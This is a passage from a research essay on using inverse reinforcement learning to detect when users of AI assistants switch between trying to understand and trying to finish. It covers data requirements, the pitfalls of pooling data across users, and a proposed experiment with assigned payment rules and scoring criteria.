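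In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how three chatbot platforms respond to vulnerable users, treating the chatbot rather than the user as the demonstrator. They sorted users' messages into five states, such as distress or seeking help, and chatbots' replies into seven actions, such as giving advice or asking a follow-up question. They then estimated the transition probabilities from about 47,000 turns and applied maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

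The same approach could work with the user as the demonstrator, and the study gives an idea of how accurate the labels would be. A language model labelled the replies, and its agreement with two human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa to correct for chance, was 0.70 and 0.59, compared with 0.66 between the annotators. But the model found only about a third of the replies that the humans marked as setting boundaries, pushing back or referring the user elsewhere. If it missed as many of the messages in which people give up on understanding something, a reward model would detect the change in goal late or not at all.

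### How much data a conversation provides

The labyrinth analyses by Ke and colleagues and by Sheng and colleagues used 119,000 steps in a maze with 127 states and four actions. Collecting as many decisions from people using an assistant would take 5,950 sessions of 20 turns each. The average mouse took 11,900 steps in one night, and a person who had one such session a day would need about 20 months to make as many decisions.

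The mice also visited each state about 940 times on average. In free text, almost no conversation returns to exactly the same state, so the researcher has to group messages into categories, and those categories limit which goals the model can distinguish. The maze's layout is also known and fixed, whereas what follows a request in a conversation depends on the assistant, which may change with every software update.

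Longer sessions can also give a model more examples of each switch. A 500-step trajectory can contain several trips to the water and back, while a 20-turn session may contain one switch or none, and the students made only ten choices each.

However, one message can contain far more information than one step in a maze. For example, a person may write "I just need the answer". A good model of text could therefore need far fewer turns than this comparison suggests, but nobody has measured how many.

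### What pooling across users hides

With so few decisions per person, researchers have to combine data from people who differ. *A Generalized Apprenticeship Learning Framework for Modeling Heterogeneous Student Pedagogical Strategies* (2024) allows for students who want to learn, who want to be efficient, or who are not trying to learn. In data from ten people driving on a simulated highway, the fitted rewards fell into four groups. Three drivers kept to the right and overtook slow cars, five cared mainly about speed, and the other two each formed a separate group. A single reward fitted to all ten drivers would blend these styles.

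Pooling data across people can also produce a spurious change in goals. Suppose half the users of an assistant want quick answers and leave after five turns, while the other half want to understand and stay for twenty. No one's goal changes, but a model whose reward drifts along one time course for all users would infer a sharp rise in interest in understanding after turn five.

A switching model that treats each session separately can still make wrong predictions if it assumes that all users have the same switching probability. Suppose half the users never stop trying to understand, while the others switch to finishing with probability 0.2 after each turn and never switch back. Even if the researcher could see the modes, a single probability fitted to 20-turn sessions would be about 0.04. The fitted model would predict that 82% of users are still trying to understand after five turns, when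 the true figure is 66%. It would also give every user the same small chance of switching on each turn, which hides the difference between the two groups.

Heavy users can also distort a pooled model. In Chu and colleagues' data, conversations with the companion chatbot Replika had a median of 30 turns but a mean of 564, because a few were extremely long. If every turn counted equally, those few would largely determine the result.

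A compromise is to share the rewards across people but give each person their own switching probabilities, drawn from a common distribution. This requires several sessions per person.

### A proposed study

Ordinary logs do not record what people wanted, so researchers cannot use them to check whether an inferred switch is correct. An experiment could assign the goals instead. The design proposed below uses provisional numbers, which the researchers should check by simulation before recruiting anyone.

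Participants solve short problems with an AI assistant. Under the "understand" rule, they earn money for similar problems they later solve without help. Under the "finish" rule, they earn money for each problem completed now. Each person does four sessions of 20 decisions in random order, on different topics:

| Session | Payment rule | Message at a random turn from 6 to 15 | Correct report |
|---|---|---|---|
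| Steady, "understand" | Stays the same | A neutral notice | No switch |
| Steady, "finish" | Stays the same | A neutral notice | No switch |
| Changed goal | Changes | The new payment rule | A switch near that turn |
| Changed information | Stays at "understand" | The later test will reuse these problems with new numbers | No switch |

The last session is the hardest for the methods because someone who learns that the test will reuse the problems may start asking for full solutions to memorise the steps. This looks like a switch to the goal of finishing the problems, although the person is still working towards the same test. The neutral notices show whether an interruption alone changes behaviour. Participants know from the start that the payment rule might change, which avoids deception, but they don't know when, so they can't plan around the date.

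Participants choose among five buttons: try a step, ask for a hint, ask for an explanation, ask for the full solution, or move on. Each state combines one of five stages of progress on a problem with the assistant's latest reply (none yet, hint, explanation or solution), which gives 20 states. If 300 people take part, they make 24,000 decisions, or 1,200 per state on average. The labyrinth data has about five times as many steps in total but fewer per state (940). If the methods work here, a second round could use typed messages, which a language model would sort into the same five actions.

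The assistant sometimes gives a different kind of help from the one requested. This happens at random, with recorded probabilities, so that researchers can separate the assistant's effect on the user from its reaction to the user. Its replies are always correct and never press anyone to continue or give up, and everyone receives all the solutions afterwards.

In half the sessions, chosen at random, participants also answer two questions at a few random points: what they are trying to do now, and how likely they think they are to solve a similar problem alone. The fitted models never receive these answers. The answers show whether people adopted the assigned goal, since some will want to learn regardless of what they are paid for, and they measure beliefs separately from goals. Comparing sessions with and without the questions shows whether asking affects behaviour.

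### Scoring the methods

The researchers fit the models to data from 200 people and keep the other 100 for the final test. The competing models should include one with a single reward, one with a single reward and memory, a simple detector of changes in how often people press each button, and a language model that predicts the goal from the session log.

**Switch times.** The adjusted Rand index can compare the inferred and assigned periods, but the distance in turns between the inferred and actual switch is easier to interpret. Always guessing turn 10 would be within two turns of the actual switch in half of the changed-goal sessions, so a method has to do clearly better than 50%. People may also take a turn or two to react, which would limit any method's precision.

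**False alarms.** The 100 reserved people provide 200 steady sessions. If a method reports a switch in 10% of them, the margin of error is roughly four percentage points. A 10% false-alarm rate could still be too high in practice. If only one ordinary session in twenty contains a change, and the method detects 80% of real changes, about 70% of its alarms will be false.

**A new assistant policy.** Another 100 people use an assistant that they know usually answers a first request for a full solution with a hint. The researchers give the models this rule but no behaviour recorded under it. A model that copies old behaviour would predict as many requests for solutions as before, while one that has recovered the rewards should predict how people adjust to usually getting a hint first.

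The results would favour a switching model if it estimated the times of the assigned changes more accurately than its competitors, detected few switches in both the steady and the changed-information sessions, and predicted behaviour with the new assistant better than a model that copied earlier behaviour. Its modes should also match the goals people reported. If it detected a switch as often after new information as after a new payment rule, it would be detecting changes in behaviour regardless of their cause. If a single reward with memory predicted everything equally well, the experiment would give no reason to infer separate goals from behaviour alone. If the language model did better using only the log, there would be little practical reason to fit a reward.

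Failure in this study would be more informative than success. The payments create two sharply different goals and a single abrupt change, which makes the problem about as easy as it can be. A method that failed here would be unlikely to work on ordinary conversations, where goals overlap and may change slowly. Success would still leave open whether the method can find changes that nobody assigned.

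A further session could test this by letting people choose, before each problem, which of the two payment rules should apply. Participants would be randomly assigned an assistant that mostly gives full solutions or one that mostly explains. If the first group increasingly chooses the "finish" rule, the assistant has changed what people choose to work for, and their answers about their own ability help to show whether they have merely lost confidence. The model, fitted without these choices, should find a shift of about the same size. If it finds a shift when the choices stay the same, it is misclassifying a response to the assistant's replies as a new goal.
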